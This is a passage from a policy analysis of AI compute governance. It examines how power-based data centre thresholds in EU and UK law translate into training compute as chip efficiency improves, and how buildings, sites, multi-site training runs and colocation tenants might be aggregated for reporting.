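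Density matters to a regulator mainly because capacity is added in whole racks, and denser racks make each step larger. Three GB200 racks fit within the EU's 500 kW threshold, for a total of 540 PFLOP/s, but only two Vera Rubin racks do, for 576 PFLOP/s. An operator who wants to stay just below the threshold therefore gains only 7% in computing capacity by moving to the newer racks, although they are about a third more efficient on the table's figures. At 600 kW per rack, a single rack would exceed the threshold. Density may also improve efficiency slightly, since chips placed close together can exchange data over short copper cables, which need less power than optical links.

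### Checking the conversion against real sites

Epoch AI's estimates for individual data centres provide a check on the table. They measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same capacity. Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, had about 200,000 H100-equivalents and an IT load of 278 MW in February 2025. That is about 720 H100-equivalents, or 7.1 × 10^17 FLOP/s, per megawatt, close to the 6.8 × 10^17 in the H100 row. Colossus 2, a newer site nearby, had 280,000 H100-equivalents on 239 MW in October 2025. That is about 1,170 H100-equivalents, or 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, per megawatt, the same as the GB200 row.

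Converting megawatts to computing capacity is much less reliable when the regulator doesn't know which chips a site uses. In January 2026, Google's New Albany site and Meta's Prometheus site each had an estimated IT load of 339 MW, but New Albany had 210,000 H100-equivalents and Prometheus had 410,000. Some of the gap may be estimation error. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Two errors of that size in opposite directions could account for nearly all of a twofold difference, but it is more likely that the two sites use different chips.

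A regulator could make the same mistake with meter readings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates power monitoring as deployable today for coarse detection and notes that inspectors could convert consumption into approximate FLOP. But power alone does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and nobody has published error rates for detecting training this way. Even an inspector who knew that a hall was full of AI chips would underestimate its capacity almost fivefold by assuming A100s when the racks were Vera Rubin.

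### One megawatt over a year of training

A common rule of thumb puts 1,000 H100s in a megawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use this ratio in their study of how to enforce international AI agreements. Each H100 runs at up to 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, so the megawatt supplies about 10^18 FLOP/s. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, and Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, assume that they achieve 40% of their peak speed on average. Over the 31.5 million seconds in a year, that gives

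9.89 × 10^17 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which obliges the developer to assess and mitigate risks and report serious incidents. By the rule of thumb, a site at the UK's proposed 1 MW threshold could train such a model in about ten months.

However, the rule of thumb overestimates how many H100s a megawatt can power. It allows 1 kW per chip, but an eight-chip server needs almost 1.3 kW per chip, and the network adds to that. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 1 give about 720 chips per megawatt, which would produce 9 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, slightly below the threshold. The shortfall is small compared with the other uncertainties, and a run at 45% of peak speed would close it, but it shows that the coincidence between the two numbers can't be relied on much.

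With current hardware, whether a megawatt reaches 10^25 FLOP in a year no longer depends on rounding. At 40% utilisation, one megawatt of GB200 racks performs 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year and reaches 10^25 after eight months. A megawatt of Vera Rubin racks performs 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP in a year and reaches 10^25 after six months. A megawatt of A100s would have needed well over two years.

Developers rarely spend a full year on one training run, because competitors would release better models in the meantime. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which takes 4.7 MW of H100s, 2.7 MW of GB200 racks or 2 MW of Vera Rubin racks. All three exceed the UK's 1 MW threshold. But the enterprise threshold is 10 MW, so an AI company with its own Vera Rubin hall could train four such models at once without registering.

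Only two Vera Rubin racks fit under the EU's 500 kW threshold, and they would take about 16 months to reach 10^25 FLOP. A site could still reach that total without crossing the threshold, because a limit on power restricts how fast the site can compute, not how much it can compute over time.

The comparison is also less informative about the most advanced models than it once was. Ansari points out that the AI Act's threshold is fixed, while the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP was near the frontier in 2023, so a 1 MW hall's ability to produce one now partly reflects how far the largest developers have moved beyond that scale.

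### How fast computing per megawatt grows

Pilz and colleagues assembled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they began operating, between 2019 and early 2025. Performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and power by a factor of 2.0. The ratio suggests that computing per watt grew by a factor of 1.25 a year. At that rate, the computing that fits under a fixed power threshold would double in about three years.

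They also measured each system's efficiency directly and found faster growth of 1.34 times a year (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43), which means efficiency doubles every 2.4 years. Most of the disagreement comes from rounding. Elsewhere they give the doubling time for power as 13 months, which is 1.9 times a year rather than 2.0, and using 1.9 in the division gives 1.32. The direct measurement is the better guide because it does not combine the errors of two separate trends.

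Epoch AI's chip-level estimates cover a similar range. *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that FLOP/s per watt doubled every three years across graphics processors used for machine learning. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which looked only at the leading chips, found a doubling every two years. A third estimate comes from the largest AI sites, where record computing capacity has doubled every seven months since mid-2024 and record IT load every ten months. Together, these rates imply that computing per watt has grown by a factor of 1.43 a year.

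| Source of the estimate | Growth in FLOP/s per watt each year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, performance trend ÷ power trend | 1.25 times | 3.1 years |
| Epoch AI, machine learning processors in general | 1.26 times | 3.0 years |
| Nvidia racks in the first table, A100 to Vera Rubin | 1.30 times | 2.7 years |
| Pilz and colleagues, measured directly | 1.34 times | 2.4 years |
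| Epoch AI, leading chips | 1.40 times | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, records for the largest sites since mid-2024 | 1.43 times | 1.9 years |

For a threshold set in IT load, about 1.3 seems the best working rate for 16-bit computing. The 1.34 figure includes cooling savings, which Pilz and colleagues put at less than 5% a year and which don't increase the computing that fits within a given IT load. Without them, the rate is between 1.28 and 1.34, in line with the gain across Nvidia's racks. The 1.43 figure comes from comparing records set by different sites with different chips. It also uses H100-equivalents, which can reflect faster progress in lower-precision arithmetic.

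Small differences in the annual growth of computing per megawatt matter over the life of a law. After five years, a facility at a fixed megawatt threshold would hold 3.1 times the original computing if growth were 1.25 times a year, 3.7 times at 1.3, and 6 times at 1.43. After ten years, the figures are 9, 14 and 36 times.

There is some reason to doubt the higher rates. In January 2019 the leading machine was Summit, at the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which needed 13 MW. By March 2025 Colossus had over 50 times Summit's performance and needed about 300 MW with cooling, 23 times as much power. Computing per megawatt had therefore risen only two to two and a half times in six years, whereas growth of 1.34 times a year would have raised it about sixfold. Summit may have been unusually efficient for its time, and a comparison of two machines is weak evidence against a trend fitted to 57.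 Still, the trend is an average, and individual sites can differ widely from it.

Efficiency also improves in steps, when a site installs a new generation of chips. Expanding with the same chips leaves computing per megawatt unchanged. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, grew from 398 MW to 910 MW between June 2025 and March 2026, and its computing rose from 300,000 to 690,000 H100-equivalents, or about 750 per megawatt at both dates. A UK operator just below the reporting threshold who replaced 0.99 MW of A100s with Vera Rubin racks could have four to five times the computing within weeks, with no change in registration status.

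### A shrinking share of the largest sites

A fixed megawatt threshold holds more computing each year, but the largest sites are growing faster. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle reached 1,037 MW of IT load by November 2026, passing the September record of 946 MW at Colossus 2. In February 2025 the largest site was Colossus 1, at 278 MW. One megawatt was 0.36% of the largest site's power then and just under 0.1% by November 2026.

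Improved chips do not slow this decline, provided that small and large sites can buy them equally. If both use the same hardware, then

share of the largest site = (threshold × FLOP/s per watt) ÷ (largest site's power × FLOP/s per watt)

and the efficiency terms cancel. What remains is the threshold divided by the power of the largest site. On the 2019–2025 trend the share halves every year, and on Epoch AI's trend since mid-2024 it halves every ten months. A megawatt of GB200 racks has about 60% more computing than a megawatt of the H100s in Colossus 1, but it is a far smaller fraction of what the leading companies have.

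Site power may not keep doubling every ten months. If it did, the largest site would reach about 3,600 MW by May 2028, but Epoch AI expects the largest by then to be Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW. Going from 278 MW to 2,263 MW in a little over three years is growth of 1.9 times a year, closer to the longer trend. Pilz and colleagues extrapolate to 9,000 MW for one site in 2030 and consider power the most likely constraint, which could lead companies to spread training runs over several locations. The largest single site would then be a poor guide to the size of the largest training runs.

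The share that 1 MW represents depends on what it is compared with. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned supercomputers consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required, not counting the experiments that precede a run. In early 2025, 1 MW was therefore closer to 4% of the power of a machine just big enough for a record training run, compared with 0.4% for the largest supercomputer. It was 0.003% of the power of all the world's AI data centres, which Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts at about 30,000 MW in late 2025. A regulator who wants the threshold to track "the frontier" would have to specify which of these comparisons to use.

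### Lower precision and better algorithms

The rates above are for 16-bit arithmetic, in which each number takes up 16 bits of memory. Chips can work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and developers have adopted these as they learned to use them without harming the model. Pilz and colleagues describe a shift in AI training from 32-bit to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit arithmetic between 2019 and 2025.

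Nvidia has designed its newest chips around the shift to lower-precision formats. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Rubin performs about 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations per second as GB200, but about 3.5 times as many in 8-bit and 4-bit formats. Nvidia's figures for its 100 MW site work out to 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s per megawatt in 16-bit, 7 × 10^18 in 8-bit and 1.4 × 10^19 in 4-bit training, all on the same hardware. From the H100 to Vera Rubin, computing per megawatt rises by a factor of 2.4 in 16-bit and about five in 8-bit.

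Even H100-equivalents depend on the number format. A megawatt of Vera Rubin racks equals about 1,600 H100s if both chips run 16-bit arithmetic, and about 3,500 if both run 8-bit. Pilz and colleagues convert systems at the lowest precision the chips support, down to 8-bit, which would give the higher number. The format matters just as much in the training example. With 8-bit arithmetic throughout and the same 40% utilisation, a megawatt of Vera Rubin racks would perform 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, almost nine times the AI Act's threshold.

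That is probably an upper limit for real training. Some steps still need higher precision, and faster arithmetic leaves chips waiting longer for data from memory, so utilisation is likely to fall. An 8-bit operation also contributes less than a 16-bit one because its result is less exact. Unlike the gains from better manufacturing, the gains from lower precision will run out, because precision can't fall much below 4 bits.

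The output of a trained model can grow faster than computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference, which means running models on tasks with many steps, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims that the GB200's generation produces up to 50 times more output per megawatt than the H100's on one model, and that Vera Rubin adds up to another tenfold gain. These are best-case figures from the company that sells the chips. The gains come from memory, networking and software as well as arithmetic, so they can't be added to FLOP/s, but they matter to a regulator concerned with how many AI systems a site can run.

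Algorithmic progress is a separate multiplier. As developers find better designs and training methods, they need fewer operations to reach the same performance. Researchers estimate this progress by comparing how much computing older and newer models needed to do equally well on a test. If a model required 10^25 FLOP one year and an equally good one required 4 × 10^24 FLOP the next, algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 that year, and a fixed amount of hardware became 2.5 times as useful.

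Estimates of this rate for language models vary far more than the estimates for hardware. The better-known ones are between 2.5 and 3 times a year. A more sceptical calculation gives roughly 30% a year since 2017. It is based on about a fivefold gain in standard designs since GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and assumes that GPT-3 was little better than the designs of 2017. It excludes newer designs that use only part of the model for each word. Sceptics also object that researchers have compared newer models with older ones that were not trained with their own best settings, which makes later progress look larger.

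Combining hardware growth of 1.25 to 1.43 times a year with algorithmic progress of 1.3 to 3 times a year, the usefulness of a fixed megawatt would grow by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3 a year, or between 4 and 80 over three years. Nearly all of that range comes from the estimates of algorithmic progress. Writing the result into law as a forecast would be rash, but even the low end is faster than growth from hardware alone.

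### Which purposes a fixed threshold can still serve

A fixed power threshold works indefinitely for grid planning, because a 1 MW load will put the same demand on a cable in 2035 as it does today, whatever chips are used. The grid demand at the threshold changes only if the threshold counts IT load and PUE changes.

As hardware gets denser, a power threshold meant to identify everyone with a certain amount of computing becomes too high. If 1 MW was the right level for H100s, the same amount of computing now fits into about 0.4 MW of Vera Rubin racks, so operators with sites between 0.4 and 1 MW can have that much without reporting it. Similarly, reaching the 10^20 FLOP/s threshold in a revoked US order would have taken about 150 MW of H100s and takes about 60 MW now. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot data centres above 10 MW, because these need large and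 distinctive cooling equipment, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. A 10 MW site holds about 7,000 H100s, or Vera Rubin racks equivalent to 16,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, so the amount of computing that someone could hide from satellites also rises with each generation.

The same threshold becomes too low relative to the frontier. A threshold set at 1% of the largest site's power would have been about 3 MW in February 2025 and would be about 10 MW now. If the threshold stayed at 1 MW, a growing share of the operators required to report would have no prospect of training a leading model.

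These two problems call for opposite corrections, which helps explain why people who agree that thresholds go out of date disagree about whether to raise or lower them. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the AI Act's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, which makes sense if the threshold should single out the most advanced models. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that thresholds have to come down over time, because algorithmic progress reduces the computing needed for dangerous capabilities. If the worry is what a given amount of computing can do, their argument is stronger, since a model does not become less dangerous when a rival builds a bigger one. The case for raising a threshold is better when a regulator has few staff and wants to watch only the leading developers. UK ministers would need to choose between these aims before deciding whether to raise or lower the 1 MW figure.

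## Counting buildings and sites together

A threshold of 500 kW or 1 MW applies to a data centre, so the law must also define what counts as one data centre. Suppose a company has four halls, each with 400 kW of installed IT equipment, and links them by fibre so that they can work on one job. Each hall is below the EU's 500 kW threshold, but together they have 1.6 MW. If they were full of H100 servers, they would hold about 1,150 chips and could perform about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

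An aggregation rule determines which buildings, sites or owners to add together before applying a threshold. For this company, that rule matters more than the exact threshold. Lowering the threshold to 450 kW would still leave every hall exempt, while counting any two halls together would make them subject to reporting.

### Possible tests

The results depend on how the four halls are arranged. Suppose Halls 1 and 2 share a building and a grid connection. Hall 3 is on the same campus, 150 metres away, with its own connection. Hall 4 is in another town, 12 km away. The company operates all four and uses them to train one model.

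| Test | Total that includes Hall 1 | What it leaves out | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same building | 0.8 MW | The building next door | Floor plans |
| Same campus | 1.2 MW | Nearby halls outside the boundary | Site plans and land records |
| Within 250 metres | 1.2 MW | Anything further away | Coordinates and an agreed measuring point |
| Shared grid connection | 0.8 MW | Halls with their own supply | The grid company's records |
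| Common control | 1.6 MW | Halls that other companies run for the same user | Company records and operating contracts |
| Shared private network | 1.6 MW | Halls linked in ways the rule doesn't list | Network plans and fibre leases |
| Joint use for one job | 1.6 MW | Halls that are idle or working separately | Logs of which machines ran which job |

A same-building test, which counts hardware together only if it is in one building, is the easiest to apply because a floor plan is enough to check it. It works for a bank with servers on two floors, but not for an AI developer that adds capacity one building at a time. A campus test covers the extra buildings if the rule defines a campus. Defining one can be difficult, because the fence, the land title and the planning permission may each give a different boundary, and a public road may divide the site.

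A distance test avoids that argument, though the rule has to specify where to measure from, because two plots can touch while the halls on them are 300 metres apart. The rule also needs a second condition, because on a crowded industrial estate, distance alone would group a small firm's server room with the data centres of unrelated companies.

Common control is the usual second condition. It works better than common ownership because an operator may lease its halls from different landlords. J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guides, gives an example from US greenhouse gas reporting in which two tenants share a business park. One tenant runs three buildings and has to consider them together, while the other tenant's single building counts separately. The rule also has to cover subsidiaries and sister companies, or the total would depend on how a corporate group divides its buildings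 among its companies.

The main advantage of a grid connection test is that the regulator can use the grid company's records instead of relying on the operator. But a large campus may have several connections, and one substation may supply an estate of unrelated firms. A network test has to specify a kind of link, such as private fibre above a certain speed, because the internet already links nearly all data centres.

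Joint use is the test closest to what an AI regulator wants to know, which is whether the machines form one computing cluster, but it is also the hardest to check. The evidence is in the operator's scheduling software, and the answer can change from week to week. A hall might join a training run in March and serve customers on its own in April. A rule that covers halls the operator *can* use together would be more stable, but it would require judging whether the network allows joint use.

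A register cannot show whether operators are deliberately building just below its threshold, because those sites never appear in it. The UK government's figures imply that there are about 22 sites between 0.5 and 1 MW before the new law takes effect, which could serve as a baseline. A later survey could show whether that group has grown faster than the rest of the market.

### Groups of structures in the EU and UK texts

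Both the EU and UK definitions allow several buildings to count as one data centre, but neither gives a test for when they do. Under the European Commission's 2024 regulation, an operator submits one report for a data centre, whether it is one structure or a group. The operator states in the report which it is and, for a group, adds up the floor areas of all the buildings.

Two of the regulation's recitals (introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but impose no duties) limit this. Operators should report separately for every data centre with "a different physical location", even within one member state. Each data centre on a campus, meaning a facility that houses more than one data centre, also needs its own report.

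The operator of four 400 kW halls on one plot of land reports 1.6 MW if the halls are a group of structures forming one data centre, but nothing if they are four data centres on a campus. The regulation has no rule for deciding whether two halls with shared cooling are one data centre, although it has a detailed rule for how much of a shared cooling plant's floor area to count when the building also contains offices. The term "physical location" is also unclear, since it could mean an address or a plot of land, and the reporting form identifies the location only by municipality.

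Separate reports make sense for an energy scheme, because a campus-wide average would hide one badly cooled building. They would also suit an AI register, as long as the threshold applied to the combined total first. The EU text uses the same boundary to decide which sites to add together when determining who reports and which sites to list separately in the report, although these are different questions.

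The Commission can see every report in the register, so it could later add up a company's entries across the EU, but the total would leave out every site below 500 kW.

The UK Parliament bill defines a structure to include part of a building or a group of structures. Four adjoining halls could therefore count as one data centre with a rated IT load of at least 1.6 MW, above the 1 MW threshold. If the company used them only for its own IT needs, the 10 MW enterprise threshold would apply, and they would be out of scope whether or not Ofcom counted them together. The bill sets no maximum distance between buildings and doesn't require a common owner. But it describes a data centre as a structure with supporting infrastructure for electricity, cooling, security or resilience, so adjoining halls that share these systems are probably a group. Hall 4, which is 12 km away and has its own systems,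 probably isn't part of it.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's explanatory notes contain no test for a group either. They describe the clause as covering "entities managing a significant amount" of data centre service, which could suggest adding up all the data centres a company runs. But the threshold refers to the rated IT load of "the data centre", and a court would follow that wording over the notes.

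The same bill has a much more thorough aggregation rule for its 300 MW threshold, which applies to companies that control customers' electricity use remotely. The total includes every car charger, heat pump or other smart appliance that a company manages, wherever it is. About 43,000 home car chargers at 7 kW each would reach the threshold. If a company sends its signals through an intermediary, the appliances still count towards the company's total, and they also count towards the intermediary's total if the intermediary has authority to adjust the signals.

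Parliament's drafters added the appliances together because one company can switch them all at once. The four halls are similar, since one operator can assign them all to the same job. A data centre rule could use almost the same structure as the appliance rule, adding up the IT load that one company controls, including any halls it runs through an agent.

### How England's Environment Agency draws the boundary

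The Environment Agency, which regulates pollution in England, already has to decide which data centre buildings count as one site when it permits their backup diesel generators. A site needs a permit for large combustion plants once its generators have a combined thermal input of 50 MW, which is the rate at which they can use energy from fuel. When exact figures are unavailable, the agency assumes the generators are 35% efficient, so the threshold corresponds to about 17.5 MW of electrical capacity. Spare generators count in full, so a site with twice as many as it needs would reach the threshold at a load of about 8.75 MW, or 6.7 MW of IT load at a PUE of 1.3.

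*Data Centre FAQ* (Tee, 2018), a working draft for the agency, sets out how officials should decide whether nearby buildings with the same operator are one site. Buildings may count as close if they are separated by a road of up to about 100 metres, or are within sight of each other at up to about 250 metres. Officials also look for shared staff and procedures, and for practical links such as shared fuel tanks, a dedicated power cable between buildings or generator tests that the operator runs as a group. The closer the buildings are, the less evidence of other links the agency needs. Two buildings that are too far apart may still belong to one site if a third stands between them.

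The Environment Agency has used this approach. Its *Application Bespoke A001 Decision Document* (2025) treated two separately managed data centre units as one installation because they were close together and had the same legal operator. Their 21 generators had a combined thermal input of 72.4 MW. In *Decision Document YP3329SB*, the agency permitted all 37 generators at a phased site together, although 17 were planned for 2024 and 20 for 2025. A compute register would need to treat phases the same way, because AI campuses often open one hall at a time.

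In *Decision Document NP3829SP* (2023), the Environment Agency noted that a local grid failure would start the backup generators at most of the data centres in a cluster on the same grid. But it was not concerned about the combined effect on air quality of the cluster and the site it was assessing, because the site was 2.3 km away.

The 100-metre and 250-metre figures come from EU rules on where to place air-quality monitors. They make sense for exhaust fumes but would be arbitrary for computing, where a 2.3 km fibre link is short. The method's combination of distance, practical links and common management is more useful, though it leaves operators uncertain until an official decides. The guidance seems hard to finalise. *Data Centre FAQ* (Tee, 2022) was still a draft at version 21, with the same headings on "same operator" and "same site".

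US air-pollution rules also count nearby plants under common control together. The law firm Williams Mullen's *Time to Make a Change* explains that a plant below a permit threshold on its own can exceed it once officials add a neighbour, and may then need expensive pollution controls. Some states use a numerical test. For oil and gas sites, a rule published by the Illinois General Assembly (2025) treats equipment on separate sites as adjacent if the sites are within a quarter of a mile (400 metres) of each other and share equipment such as storage tanks. Operators can apply this test themselves, but it would exclude a site 410 metres away even if that site shared all its equipment.

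### The 80 MW limit for small power producers

A rule in US energy law combines fixed distances with judgement. Under a 1978 act, electricity utilities generally have to buy power from renewable producers of up to 80 MW, counting any other facilities at the same site. For years the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) treated plants as one site if they were within a mile of each other, used the same energy source and had the same or affiliated owners. Utilities complained that developers were splitting large wind and solar projects into pieces just over a mile apart.

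FERC changed the rule in Order 872, issued in July 2020. Affiliated plants that use the same energy source still count as one site if they are within one mile of each other, and nobody can contest this. Plants ten miles or more apart are always separate. FERC presumes that plants between those distances are separate, but a utility or another objector can present evidence that they are one site. Relevant evidence includes shared grid connections, control equipment, land, financing or sales contracts.

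If one company owns three 30 MW solar farms half a mile apart, their combined 90 MW exceeds the limit. At four miles apart, the farms qualify unless somebody proves that they operate as one project, and at 12 miles they qualify regardless. In the data centre example, the rule would automatically count Hall 3 as part of the same facility. Hall 4 is about seven and a half miles away, so it would count separately until somebody showed it was part of the same operation. A joint training run would be strong evidence of that.

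The arrangement depends on someone having a reason to object. Utilities have one, because they must buy the power. Nobody has a similar interest in whether a data centre appears in a register, so the regulator would have to find the evidence itself. A better rule for AI would reverse the presumption in the middle zone and count halls together unless the operator showed that they worked separately. The operator already has the network plans and job records needed to show this.

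The outer limit also fits solar farms better than computing. The US statute concerns plants at the same site, so two plants must be clearly separate beyond some distance, but no such distance exists for halls linked by fibre.

### The 20 MW limit in emissions trading

Under the EU emissions trading system, plants need allowances for the carbon dioxide they emit. The directive covers an installation if its fuel-burning units have a total rated thermal input of more than 20 MW. An installation includes other activities on the same site that are technically connected to the main activity and could affect its emissions. Separate boilers and generators therefore count together even if each is far below 20 MW.

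Only units of 3 MW thermal or more count when deciding whether a site is covered, according to a guide for data centre operators from techUK, the UK technology industry's trade body. Once a site is covered, the operator has to include all its units, however small, when calculating emissions and buying allowances. techUK also warns in the guide that other environmental rules add up generators differently, so one site can have several official totals.

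The EU's data centre scheme does not separate coverage from reporting in this way. A compute register could ignore very small sites when deciding whether an operator is covered, then require covered operators to list all their sites. In emissions trading, the minimum unit is 15% of the threshold. For a 500 kW threshold, the same proportion would set the minimum at 75 kW, so all four 400 kW halls would count.

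Any minimum creates a gap of its own. A site with seven generators of 3.2 MW thermal falls under emissions trading, but a site with eight of 2.8 MW doesn't, although both total 22.4 MW. A lower minimum leaves a smaller gap. For AI hardware, lawmakers would also have to lower the minimum over time, like any other threshold set in power.

### Adding up an operator's whole estate

Some people in the industry want the test to ignore where sites are located. At a panel discussion reported in Capacity's *Managing national and international data centre reporting requirements in 2025* (2025), the consultant John Booth argued that the EU should add up an operator's small sites. His example was telecom companies, which keep equipment in large numbers of exchanges and equipment rooms. He said that a telecom operator's combined sites could be as big as a large colocation site, yet such companies had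 "managed to escape the net". He also blamed telecom lobbying for the increase in the EU threshold from 100 kW to 500 kW, a reason that does not appear in the Commission's own study.

The arithmetic supports Booth's main point. A company with 300 equipment rooms of 60 kW each has 18 MW of IT load but no site near 500 kW. Leaving out that load is a serious omission for an energy scheme.

The telecom example fits AI less well than the principle behind it does. Most of the equipment in an exchange routes calls and data, and the EU definition counts network equipment at full value, so a telecom company could reach a high total without owning any accelerators. But an AI register is meant to show who holds large amounts of computing capacity, and spreading that capacity over more buildings does not reduce it. Fifty halls of 400 kW each, full of H100 servers, would contain about 14,000 H100s.

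*Capacity* reports no direct answer to Booth from the operators on the panel, but they objected to the burden of reporting in general. Mark Moloney of CyrusOne, which runs data centres across Europe, said operators could not share information they did not have or own. He also warned that overly restrictive rules could push companies to other regions. Luisa Cardani of techUK said contracts and non-disclosure agreements made it hard for some of the group's members to provide data.

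These objections are weaker against estate-wide totals than against the EU form as a whole. Moloney's first concern was with figures on customers' servers, but a telecom company usually owns the equipment in its exchanges. It also could not move those exchanges abroad, because they have to be near its customers. A better objection comes from Andy Lawrence of the Uptime Institute, a research and advisory body for the industry, who said operators were collecting even some simple data poorly. An inventory of 300 unstaffed rooms is likely to contain mistakes. A single annual return listing each room's location, installed power and number of accelerators would keep the work manageable, because most rooms would have no accelerators.

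The burden would be much greater if a company's total across all its sites also triggered the duties in the UK bill. According to Business Quarter, operators would have to send an initial notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. Security duties like these would be hard to justify at every 60 kW equipment room. Lawmakers could use the company's total to decide which companies submit an inventory and keep the site threshold for all other duties.

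The UK government has taken a different approach to small sites. In a parliamentary committee debate in February 2026, the Conservative MP Alison Griffiths said that a large backup facility could pose less risk than a small one that many services depend on. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that capacity was a proxy and pointed to the bill's critical supplier power. Regulators would use that power on one site at a time, so it would not reveal a company with many small sites.

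The bill also excludes public communications networks and services, which have their own security rules under the Communications Act 2003. The exclusion applies to the network service rather than the company, so a telecom group that also rented out data centre space might still have to register that part of its business.

For ordinary UK data centres, counting an operator's sites together would add little at present. Ten operators control two thirds of live capacity, according to the UK government, and only about 14 to 25 MW of known capacity is in sites below 1 MW. The case for counting sites together is much stronger at the 10 MW enterprise threshold. An AI company with three 9 MW data centres in different cities, all for its own use, would have 27 MW and room for about 19,000 H100s without having to register any of the sites. If the threshold applied to the company's total capacity, it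 would have to register after opening the second site.

### One training run at several sites

The largest AI developers now spread single training runs over several sites for ordinary engineering reasons. In November 2025, Microsoft announced a data centre in the Atlanta area, linked by a dedicated fibre network to its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, more than 1,000 km away. The company explained that large training jobs were outgrowing the power and space available at any one facility. Google's technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models (2025) describes a training run in which several groups of 8,960 chips, in more than one data centre, worked in step.

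A training run can be spread across several sites because some of its chips need to communicate less often than others. Chips within a server or rack share the work of each calculation and exchange data constantly, so they have to be close together. Sites can instead each keep a full copy of the model and process different training data, then exchange and combine the changes they have calculated at the end of each step.

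The link speed this requires depends mainly on the size of the model and the length of a step. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and the sites send each change as a 2-byte number. Each site then has 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, to send. If a step takes 20 seconds and the exchange can overlap with the next calculation, the link needs

16 terabits ÷ 20 seconds = 0.8 terabits per second

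in each direction. That is the capacity of a single fast port on a modern data centre switch, though a real system would need more to allow for bursts and failures. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fibre, a negligible delay in a 20-second step. Researchers at Google DeepMind also showed in 2023, using small models, that sites could exchange updates hundreds of times less often and still train a good model.

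A distance test would therefore fail for the very largest training runs, whether the limit was 250 metres or ten miles. The consequences differ from those in the four-hall example, because each of Microsoft's two sites is far above any threshold in this field and would appear in a register that covered it. But the register would not show that the two sites can operate as one machine, so a regulator who looked only at individual entries would underestimate the largest run the company could carry out.

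An extra question could fill this gap without changing who has to report. Operators would name any other sites they had used with this one on a single training job during the year, and any they had linked to it for that purpose. The second part matters because a new link may not carry its first job until after the reporting date. Operators know the answer because they have to plan the fibre, power and schedule long before a run begins.

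For small halls, joint use would have to count in deciding whether they meet the threshold. Common control is the more practical starting point, because a regulator can check it from company records and it does not change from week to week. A joint-use test could then bring in halls that work on the same job but are run by different companies, which a control test would miss. If the halls are in different countries, each national regulator would see only its part of the total unless governments agreed to exchange entries.

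## Colocation and rented capacity: who has to report

The company that runs a data centre often doesn't use the machines inside, and in those cases adding up an operator's halls doesn't show how much computing a company controls. Core Scientific runs sites where CoreWeave owns the AI hardware and rents it to companies that build models. At New Carlisle, Amazon runs the campus and Anthropic uses it. A law that makes data centre operators report would require filings from Core Scientific and Amazon, but not from Anthropic or CoreWeave's customers.

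Renting is also becoming more common in ordinary computing. Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) found that, for the first time, third-party facilities and services account for a larger share of IT workloads than company-owned data centres. The comparison is by facility, not by total capacity, so it is weak evidence of where AI chips are.

### What each company knows

Up to five parties can have a role in a shared data centre. The building owner leases out the property, and the operator runs the power, cooling and security. The equipment owner buys the servers. A cloud provider rents out computing time on them, and the customer runs the job. One company may fill several of these roles, as Amazon does at New Carlisle. Sometimes a finance company holds legal title to the chips and leases them to the cloud provider.

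| Role | Knows about power | Knows about chips | Knows about use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building owner | Size of the supply, at most | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |
| Operator | Contracted and metered power for each tenant | Number of racks and the cooling they need | When the load rises and falls |
| Equipment owner | Nameplate power and server readings | Model, number and location | Its own jobs, if it runs any |
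| Cloud provider | The same, if it owns the servers | Model, number and location | Which customer had which chips, and when |
| Customer | Usually nothing | Type and number rented | The job itself, and every provider it rents from |

The operator can often guess what hardware a tenant has. A tenant that orders liquid cooling for 150 kW racks is almost certainly installing AI servers, but the operator can't reliably tell from this which generation of chips the servers use.

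Only the customer knows how much computing capacity it uses across all providers. But it may not know which buildings it is using, because cloud companies usually sell capacity by region, and a region can contain several data centres.

### Ten buildings and one missing name

Suppose fifty unrelated tenants share a 5 MW colocation site, with 100 kW each. The site is well above both the EU and UK thresholds, so its operator has to report. The entry looks more significant than it is. Although 5 MW could power about 3,600 H100s, no tenant has room for more than about 70, and nobody can use the whole site for one job.

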